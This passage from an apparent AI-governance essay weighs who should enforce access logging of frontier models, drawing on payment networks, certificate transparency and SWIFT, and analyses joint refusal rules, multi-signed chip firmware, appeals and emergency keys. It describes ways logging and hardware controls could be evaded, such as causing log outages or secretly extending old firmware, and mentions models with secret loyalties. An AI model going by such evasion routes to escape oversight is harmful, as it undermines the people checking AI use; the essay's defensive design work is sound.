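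All of these statements could be true. If the company at the top has a vague rule about its reputation, and each company below it interprets the rule cautiously, a shop can lose its payment service without anyone at the top deciding it should. AI computing passes through similar layers of chipmakers, distributors, hosts and developers. Some distributors of Nvidia's chips have already refused more customers than the new export rule required.

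The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, eventually objected. In March 2026 it sent letters warning PayPal, Mastercard and others about denying people access to goods and services (Beckers, 2026, *Directeur FTC keurt blokkade voor de aanschaf van bepaalde games af*).

### Whether the cases are typical

These cases are not a fair sample of how payment companies behave. They are well known because somebody lost service, and a letter that Visa ignored would rarely make the news. Without a count of the demands payment companies refused, nobody can say how often campaigners succeed. Two of the cases also concern sex, which payment companies have long treated more strictly than other subjects.

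Some refusals had better grounds than the one over games. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticizes the payment companies, but it accepts that people were using some of the AI image generators the companies had driven off a site called Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Browser makers are a counterexample. Google has added many conditions to its root program since it first required logging, and they have concerned how certificate authorities issue certificates, not what websites publish. This may be because Google's rules are technical and specific, while a rule against damaging a brand can cover almost anything. It may also be because few people outside the industry care how certificate authorities work. But many people care who uses powerful AI and for what, so an enforcer of access logs would probably come under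 the kind of pressure that Visa does.

The cases show that a company can quickly widen its conditions under pressure from people with no legal authority over it, and that a customer may wait years for a remedy. They also show that the customers most at risk are unpopular ones who bring in little revenue, since those were the customers over whom payment companies gave in to pressure. A small research group studying something controversial may be both unpopular and a minor source of revenue for its host, while a frontier developer is neither.

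### What can be said for an enforcer

There are four good replies to the argument, and together they do it considerable damage.

#### Suppliers can already refuse

Nvidia can already withhold chips, and Amazon took Parler offline with little more than a day's notice. Neither company needs access logs to cut off a customer. Anyone who fears what these companies could do with a veto therefore has reason to fear them now, and giving them a public duty would at least draw attention to that power.

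This argument is correct about the power to deny service, but it overlooks the revenue a host would risk by using it. If a customer pays a cloud host $10 billion a year, closing the account puts all of that at risk, so the host will hardly ever do it. If every use needs a receipt tied to a named person, the host could instead block one team that accounts for a thousandth of the customer's computing, and risk only about $10 million. With so much less to lose, the host could carry out the threat much more easily, and repeat it. Certificate logs had the same effect for browser makers, because they let Google reject Entrust's new certificates without breaking the old ones.

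A logging rule would also give companies a respectable reason to refuse service. A host that wanted to hurt a competitor could declare some of the competitor's receipts invalid, and the competitor would have to prove otherwise while its machines stood idle.

#### A narrow rule could reduce discretion

At present a supplier can turn a customer away for almost any reason that its contract and competition law allow. A law on access logging could instead require it to serve every customer who has a valid receipt and refuse everyone else. The supplier would then have less discretion, and so less power, than it has now.

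SWIFT's history gives this reply some support. SWIFT once refused to admit the French post office because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT had a monopoly and therefore had to open its network on fair terms. The ruling took away some of SWIFT's freedom to choose its members, but it did not stop governments from deciding whom SWIFT must exclude. In 2012 the EU ordered it to expel Iranian banks.

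The payment cases suggest that such a rule would have to exclude refusals based on brand and long delays before a remedy. Mastercard's promise to allow all lawful purchases sounds like a duty to serve, but it did little for game developers, because processors could cite Mastercard's brand as a reason to refuse. A court order eventually helped WikiLeaks, but a company that lost its computing for as long as WikiLeaks lost its card donations would probably go out of business before a court ruled in its favor.

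#### One industry can check another

Power is less dangerous when it is divided among companies with different interests, as Forethought argues about AI in general. It recommends keeping the stages of the AI business in separate companies ("vertical disintegration") and suggests discouraging AI developers from designing their own chips. It also wants contracts between developers and governments to let each side veto especially dangerous projects. A chipmaker that could stop a developer's secret project would fit this plan well, even if the chipmaker was close to a monopoly.

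Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, takes the idea further in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He suggests that two developers could inspect each other's models for secret loyalties, and that one company's AI could run a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut the robot down. He thinks two separate developers would provide much of the protection that a larger number would.

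Requiring two companies to agree makes a secret project much less likely to go ahead if the companies are independent. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a developer's leaders would go along with the project, and the same chance that its cloud host's leaders would. If they decide independently, both would agree only one time in 25. But if a president pressures both companies at once, and whatever would move one would also move the other, the chance that both agree is close to one in five, and the second company adds almost no protection.

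Real companies are somewhere in between, since hosts and chipmakers often own shares in the developers they supply. Nearly all of these companies are American, so they answer to the same government, and Davidson thinks a few separate AI companies could be in a weak position to bargain with it. One industry can therefore check another's chief executives reasonably well, but it offers much less protection against a head of state.

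#### Without an enforcer, insiders go unchecked

Without an enforcer, power stays with those who can already use unreleased models without telling anyone. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that there are few effective checks on the heads of AI companies in practice, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that an employee who tried to act as a check might lose their job. If AI could help a few people with such secret access seize a state, an enforcer that sometimes abused its position could be a much smaller danger.

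This reply defeats the argument if the argument is meant to rule out every enforcer. The argument shows that enforcement has a drawback, but not how that drawback compares with the danger of secret use.

The reply assumes that the enforcer would catch insiders. But a chipmaker can't see who is using a model, and a cloud host can't see what a developer does on other machines. A careful chief executive might evade either of them, while ordinary customers were logged and occasionally refused service. Such an enforcer would be a poor choice, because it would gain most of the five powers and do little to catch insiders.

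### Three kinds of enforcer

The balance depends mainly on who enforces the logging. The table compares a company that builds no frontier model, such as an independent cloud host, with a company that builds one, and with either kind acting on a government's orders.

| Enforcer | Whose secret use becomes harder | Whose secret use becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Builds no frontier model | Executives and staff of the developers it supplies; officials who use models on its machines | People the enforcer wants to please, such as its largest customer, if it overlooks their missing receipts |
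| Also builds a frontier model | Executives and staff of competing developers, and their customers | Its own leaders, who approve their own use and can tell what competitors are doing |
| Acts on a government's orders | Company executives, opposition politicians, legislators, and agencies out of favour | The head of government, and any officials whom the head of government exempts |

#### An enforcer without a frontier model

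A cloud host with no advanced model of its own is the least dangerous holder of the veto, because it has no such model to use in secret. But it might not enforce the logging against a major customer. Oracle, for instance, depends so much on OpenAI's business that it would be tempted to ignore OpenAI's missing receipts. OpenAI's leaders would then be no freer than they are today, but outsiders would believe that somebody was checking, and this false reassurance could make a secret project easier to run.

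#### An enforcer with a frontier model

Google could refuse to let Anthropic use AI without logs on the machines it rents from Google, but only Google's own staff could refuse unlogged use of Gemini on Google's own machines. Google's leaders would be the only people in the industry who could use a frontier model in secret, which is close to the exclusive access that the logs are supposed to prevent.

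Whether the world would be safer overall depends on how many other developers the enforcer checks, and how well. Suppose there are n developers, and in any year each has the same small chance, p, that its leaders secretly misuse a model. The expected number of cases a year is n × p. Now one developer becomes the enforcer. At each of the others the chance falls to a fraction r of what it was. At the enforcer it is multiplied by k, because its leaders have gained power over their competitors and nobody is checking them. The expected number becomes

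(n − 1) × r × p + k × p

This is larger than before when

k > n − r × (n − 1)

| | Log prevents 70% of misuse (r = 0.3) | Log prevents 20% of misuse (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | Worse if the enforcer's own risk rises more than 3.8 times | Worse if it rises more than 1.8 times |
| Two developers | Worse if it rises more than 1.7 times | Worse if it rises more than 1.2 times |

The figures are invented, but they show that the result depends on the number of developers and how well the log works. With five developers and a log that works well, the enforcer would have to become nearly four times as dangerous to cancel out the log's benefit. With two developers and a log that is easy to evade, an enforcer only a fifth more dangerous would cancel it out. Enforcement by a developer therefore makes least sense when the industry has only one or two leading companies, which is also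 when exclusive access is most dangerous.

The formula understates the danger from the enforcer in one respect, because it counts every case of misuse equally. A plotter who can cut off everyone else's AI is more likely to succeed than one who can't.

#### An enforcer under a government's orders

Government control has advantages. A government can compel companies to keep logs, while a private enforcer has to bargain with them. An elected government also has a better claim to this power than Nvidia's shareholders do. If the danger comes from a company's chief executive, a government is probably the strongest check.

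The same arrangement makes things worse if the danger comes from the head of government. Suppose a legislature's staff use a commercial model to prepare an investigation of the president. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman note in another version of their FAI article that officials and their staff often use the same models as the public. An access log would record the staff's work, and a president with influence over the enforcer could find out about it, or have their access suspended over a fault in their receipts. Meanwhile, the president's advisers could use an unreleased model without being logged, under an exemption for national security.

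Any company that became an enforcer could end up in this position, since every company is subject to some government. Choosing an enforcer in another country might not help much. SWIFT is based in Belgium, and in 2012 the United States needed European cooperation to cut off Iran's banks, but in 2018 the threat of American sanctions was enough, despite the EU's objections.

Farrell and Newman think a government that abuses a hub may gradually weaken its control over it, as others reduce their dependence or build alternatives. China began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips after the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and some European politicians responded to the Iran dispute by proposing payment channels that Washington could not control. Such alternatives take years to build, so they could come too late to help against a coup, which can be over in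 a few days.

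## How could the power to refuse be divided or bound?

Limits on the power to refuse have to be in place before anyone abuses it. Some arrangements split that power among several parties, and others restrict how one enforcer can use it. Most of them reduce speed, secrecy or the ability to catch unlogged use.

### Separate log operators

An enforcer that ran the only log could deny a customer service by withholding receipts, and could exempt its own use by issuing receipts for secret sessions. Requiring receipts from logs that other organisations run makes both harder, and so limits two of the enforcer's five powers. For website certificates, Chrome has relied on a rule that receipts come from at least two log operators since Google stopped requiring a receipt from one of its own logs. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires a new operator to declare that it is organisationally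 independent of the existing ones, and to tell Google if that changes.

Someone other than the enforcer should also keep the list of approved log operators. The same policy lets Google include logs at its "sole discretion" and remove them "at any time, and for any reason". An enforcer of access logs with that freedom could remove whichever logs a customer used.

Receipts from two logs don't prove that either one recorded the entry. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) used automated proof software and found that Certificate Transparency can identify everyone responsible for a fake certificate only if the log is honest or someone audits the receipts, as Google does for Chrome. Someone other than the enforcer and the log operators would need to run similar spot checks on an access log.

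The main drawback is a loss of secrecy. A second certificate log reveals nothing new, but a second copy of an access log shows another organisation who is using which unreleased models. Witnesses could reduce the number of full copies. A witness is an outside party that signs a log's latest fingerprint after checking that the log has only grown since the last one it signed. A rule can require signatures from a set number of witnesses. Witnesses don't examine the entries, as transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains, so they can show that everyone is seeing the same history but not that it is true.

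### Refusal by several enforcers

A rule could also require several enforcers to refuse a use before it is blocked. Suppose there are five independent enforcers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing any given logged use and a 10% chance of letting any given unlogged use pass.

If one refusal is enough to block a use, a logged use gets through only when all five approve it. The chance of wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If blocking takes three refusals, at least three enforcers must make the same mistake:

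10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If all five are needed, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The chances of letting unlogged use pass are the same numbers in reverse order.

| Refusals needed to block a use | Chance of refusing a logged use | Chance of passing an unlogged use |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| Three | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| Five | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

The web is closest to the one-refusal rule, because a certificate authority needs every major browser to accept its certificates. That rule is very good at stopping cheats, but it lets any single enforcer shut out someone it dislikes. If a single enforcer would accept a cheat 10% of the time and refuse an honest party 10% of the time, requiring three refusals to shut someone out would make both errors rarer.

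The number of refusals required could depend on the use. One might be enough to stop someone from using an unreleased model without guardrails, because a missed case could be disastrous, while cutting off a customer's ordinary access might require all five.

Requiring enforcers to refuse jointly limits their power to deny service and makes new conditions harder to add, because several enforcers would have to adopt them. It takes more work to run, since each enforcer has to check every use and be able to affect the result. Nobody has five enforcers in that position today, and a developer running a model on its own machines has none. Competitors that agreed on whom to refuse would also risk breaking antitrust law.

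### Why shared jurisdiction matters more than the number of firms

The arithmetic assumes that the enforcers make their mistakes independently. Now add a 5% chance that one government orders all five to refuse a legitimate use. Under the three-refusal rule, the chance of wrongful refusal becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

That is almost seven times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the government. Requiring all five to refuse hardly helps, because the chance is still 5%.

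Adding firms doesn't help much either. With nine enforcers and a rule requiring five refusals, ordinary mistakes would cause a wrongful refusal less than once in a thousand cases. If the same government could command all nine, the total would still be about 5.1%. Moving some of the original five enforcers beyond that government's reach does much more:

| Enforcers the government can command, out of five | Chance of wrongful refusal when three must refuse |
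|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 1.1% |
| Two | 2.2% |
| Three or more | 5.8% |

Other governments may interfere too. If each of the five enforcers answered to a different government, and each government had its own 5% chance of ordering a wrongful refusal, the total would be about 2.4%. That is still less than half the figure for five enforcers under one government.

A president who can command three of the five enforcers can also order them to overlook missing receipts, which lets a secret project through even if the other two are honest.

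So no government should be able to command as many enforcers as the rule requires. That would be difficult because nearly all the companies that could act as enforcers are American. A foreign headquarters may not be enough to make a company independent of the US government, as SWIFT's case showed. A company that depends on American customers or chips should probably count as American for this purpose.

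### Chips that several parties must sign for

Joint refusal would be hardest to evade if it were built into the chip. At present, the manufacturer alone normally signs a chip's firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, in an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. This processor would check how the chip was being used and could stop it. It would accept new rules only if enough parties had signed them.

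The processor would compute a hash of the new firmware and check each signature on it against a stored list of keys. It would ignore signatures from unlisted keys, count each signer once, and accept the firmware once it had k valid signatures out of a possible n. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting one number within a fixed range might require fewer signatures.

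Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how governments could share the keys. In their basic version, every approver must sign each change to the rules. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Each version of the firmware expires after perhaps three months, and a chip locks if it has not received a new one. Without this expiry, an owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing the new firmware.

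Expiry would let one approver shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. But if too few signatures are needed, a government could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres after everyone else had accepted stricter ones. Chips could attest to the version they run, but the government might claim that any chips that didn't attest had been lost in transit.

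For licences that keep individual chips running, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. A customer's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign, as in the five-refusal rule from the earlier example. This protects customers well, but a head of state who controlled one of the keys could license a secret project.

Giving each country several keys would not necessarily spread the power. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would press their representatives to vote together.

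In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and classes shared control over the start of training runs as speculative. "No prototype exists", and nobody has settled what should happen when a signer fails to respond. Researchers have also proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions, but Ansari found no detailed design.

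Some of the technology needed to divide this power already exists. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) presents an open-source security block for data-centre chips, including GPUs. According to CHIPS Alliance, its specification provides for two signatures on firmware, so that the manufacturer can vouch for the code and the chip's owner can control updates. The owner would be a poor second signer for an access log, because it may be the developer whose staff the log is meant to check. Four American companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, settle Caliptra's major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so three can outvote the fourth. However, the US government has authority over all four.

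A smaller device, which checks logs and does not run AI models, comes a little closer to dividing the power to refuse. transparency.dev's *ArmoredWitness Trusted OS* describes the device's operating system, which must carry signatures from two keys and appear in a public log. However, the build instructions don't require two different organisations to hold the keys.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker started work on them. Adding parts to existing machines could be faster, but those parts could be easier to tamper with. With either approach, the jointly signed rules could at most restrict a chip to running an approved program that logs its users.

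### Published criteria and outside appeal

An enforcer that doesn't have to explain itself can add whatever conditions it likes. Published criteria make new conditions visible, and notice gives people time to comply or object. Google publishes criteria and gives notice when it retires a failing certificate log. On 9 July 2025, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that the log had suffered unrecoverable errors, and set a cut-off of 24 July for new receipts. That October, Google added an explanation of how it judges the seriousness of a log's failure and how it is likely to respond, which DeBlasio (2025) announced to log operators in *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*.

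Two weeks' notice is fair to an honest customer, but it could also give someone enough time to carry out a plot. A company should therefore have to give notice before it imposes new rules or closes an account, but not before it refuses a single unlogged use, which the customer can fix immediately by logging it.

Published criteria are also weak if the enforcer has the final say on what they mean. Google sets detailed rules for logs but, in the same policy, reserves the right to remove a log for any reason. An outside appeal body could overturn wrongful refusals and strike down new conditions. It would need some legal backing, perhaps from laws that require record-keeping, because an enforcer could ignore a body that only gave advice.

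Combining an appeal body with the separate logs would divide the power among three roles. Log operators record uses and issue receipts but cannot refuse anyone. Enforcers refuse uses that lack receipts but cannot issue receipts or choose the logs. The appeal body can reverse a refusal but cannot remove a log entry. A customer in a dispute with one log operator could go to another. If the appeal body wrongly sided with a customer, it could restore service, but the customer's use would still be logged.

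The appeal body could borrow from the AI auditing system that Brundage and colleagues propose. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry, and companies would have a structured chance to correct factual errors. These measures would also suit people who hear appeals about access logs. However, a government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and for access logs that could give influence to the officials whom the logs should check.

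Appeals also take time, so the appeals body would have to rule within days to spare customers a wait like WikiLeaks'. Until then, the enforcer could keep blocking the disputed use while letting the customer's other, properly logged work continue.

### Limiting what the enforcer sees

An enforcer only needs to know that a receipt is valid. The log can sign an entry's fingerprint, which lets the enforcer check the signature without learning the user's name, the model or the privileges. This sharply limits the enforcer's power to see patterns of use. It also limits the enforcer's power to add conditions, since it can't refuse a field of research that it can't recognise.

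Browser developers make a similar choice. None of the major browsers for which Treitz found information queries a log to confirm that it contains a certificate. One reason is privacy, because the query would reveal to the log's operator which site the person was visiting.

A customer could get one receipt an hour for all its uses, so that the number and timing of receipts would reveal much less. But an enforcer might then not notice an unlogged session until an hour later.

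An enforcer that can't read the log entries can't single out one named team, but it will also accept false entries. Auditors who are allowed to read the log would have to find those afterwards.

### Checking the enforcer's own use

If the enforcer has its own frontier model, someone else has to check its receipts, as Apple and Mozilla check certificates from Google's certificate authority. This is the most direct limit on the enforcer's power to exempt its own use from logging.

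Two developers that checked each other could easily trade favours, each overlooking the other's missing receipts. With three, the first could check the second, the second the third, and the third the first. No company could then repay leniency in kind, although it could still repay it with money or a contract. A neutral checker avoids this problem and is less likely to exploit what it learns, but somebody has to pay it.

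However, an outside checker could not switch off machines in the enforcer's own data centres. It could report what it found but could not refuse use of the machines, unless the chips required outside signatures.

### Expiry unless renewed

An expiry date on the enforcer's authority can weaken its power to refuse, because the veto ends unless other people renew it. But if customers' licences expire unless the enforcer renews them, it gains power, because it can refuse customers by doing nothing.

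Chrome's check on receipts lapses in this way when its list of logs is 70 days old. Google strongly encourages other browsers to adopt a similar limit, because the limit guarantees that certificate authorities can safely start using a new log within a fixed time.

The mandate to enforce access logging could expire every two years unless a legislature renewed it. That would limit all five powers, including the government's power to command the enforcer, because the government would have nothing to command once the mandate ended. But anyone who could block renewal could also end the logging. If renewal needed the president's signature, a president with a secret project could let the mandate run out. Renewal by a vote that no single office could block would be safer.

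### When a log fails

Google can't tell whether a log has failed by accident or on purpose, so it treats serious faults as deliberate and retires the log, according to Chrome's guide to the life of a log. Certificates that relied on the log don't immediately break, because receipts attached before the retirement still count if the certificate has at least one other receipt from a log in good standing. Google's engineers aim to respond to an incident within 24 hours and check what removing a log would disrupt, according to a presentation published by transparency.dev.

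AI use would need new receipts all the time, so even a short failure could matter. Suppose each log is unreachable 1% of the time and the logs fail independently. A customer that needs receipts from two particular logs would be blocked about 2% of the time, or about a week a year. If receipts from any two of five logs were enough, the customer would be blocked only when at least four were down, or less than two seconds a year. A shared software fault or a cut cable would make the actual downtime much longer.

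Access logs would also need a rule about keeping old entries. Google no longer expects operators to keep certificate logs running after it retires them. Certificates expire, so their old entries soon matter less, but investigators might need an access log years after a suspected plot. Another organisation should therefore hold a complete copy of an access log before it closes.

### In an emergency

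Sometimes people will need a model when no log is available. Hicks points out that a strict security mechanism is useless if it blocks access to medical data in an emergency, and that holding people accountable afterwards can be more practical. A hospital should not lose access to an AI system because a log is down. But if every log failure suspended the logging requirement, a plotter could avoid being logged by causing a failure.

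Storing permission in advance would help. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, recommends that no step at the moment of use require contact with the governing body. A slow process would issue signed licences, each with a computing budget and an expiry date, and chips would check them offline. Machines could similarly hold enough permission to keep working through an outage, storing their log entries to send later.

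The size of that allowance is hard to choose. Three days' worth would get a hospital through most failures, but it would also give three days to a plotter who cut the connection deliberately, which may be long enough for a coup. The allowance should therefore cover only released models with their ordinary guardrails.

A government under cyber attack might need an unguarded model during an outage. It could get one with an emergency key held jointly by, for example, a court and a legislative committee. The machine would record each use locally, and outsiders would review the record afterwards. Finding both keyholders might take hours, which is a serious delay during an attack.

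Aarne and Petrie suggest a permanent fallback for chips whose rules have expired. It would always allow small-scale computing, and they compare it to a bill of rights. They acknowledge in their technical report that if someone found a security flaw in the fallback, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

### When the enforcer ignores the rules

An enforcer could quietly break these rules by never answering a request, and that kind of refusal is hard to prove or appeal. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that someone approved an update, but proving that they did *not* sign one would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds their key.

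Enforcers could instead be required to sign every refusal, give a reason and record it in a log that someone else runs. The customer would then have evidence to show the appeal body. If an enforcer missed the deadline, the system could treat its silence as approval. But an attacker who knocked three of the five enforcers offline could then get unlogged use approved, so for privileged access it would be safer to treat silence as refusal.

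Under the three-refusal rule, a rogue enforcer can't block anyone alone. The others could also remove it by jointly signing firmware that drops it from the list of future signers. Removal would be harder under Aarne and Petrie's basic version, where every approver must agree to a change, presumably including the one facing removal.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a worse possibility, in which a state finds a secret way around the restrictions on its own chips, then refuses to sign the update that would fix the flaw. Only that state would be free of the rules, and they think that even the risk of this might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

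A single enforcer that controls the machines can ignore its published criteria until a court, a regulator or its customers stop it. Dividing the power among several enforcers makes this harder, but only while enough of them remain independent. If one government orders three of five enforcers to refuse service, the other two can publish what happened but cannot restore anyone's service.
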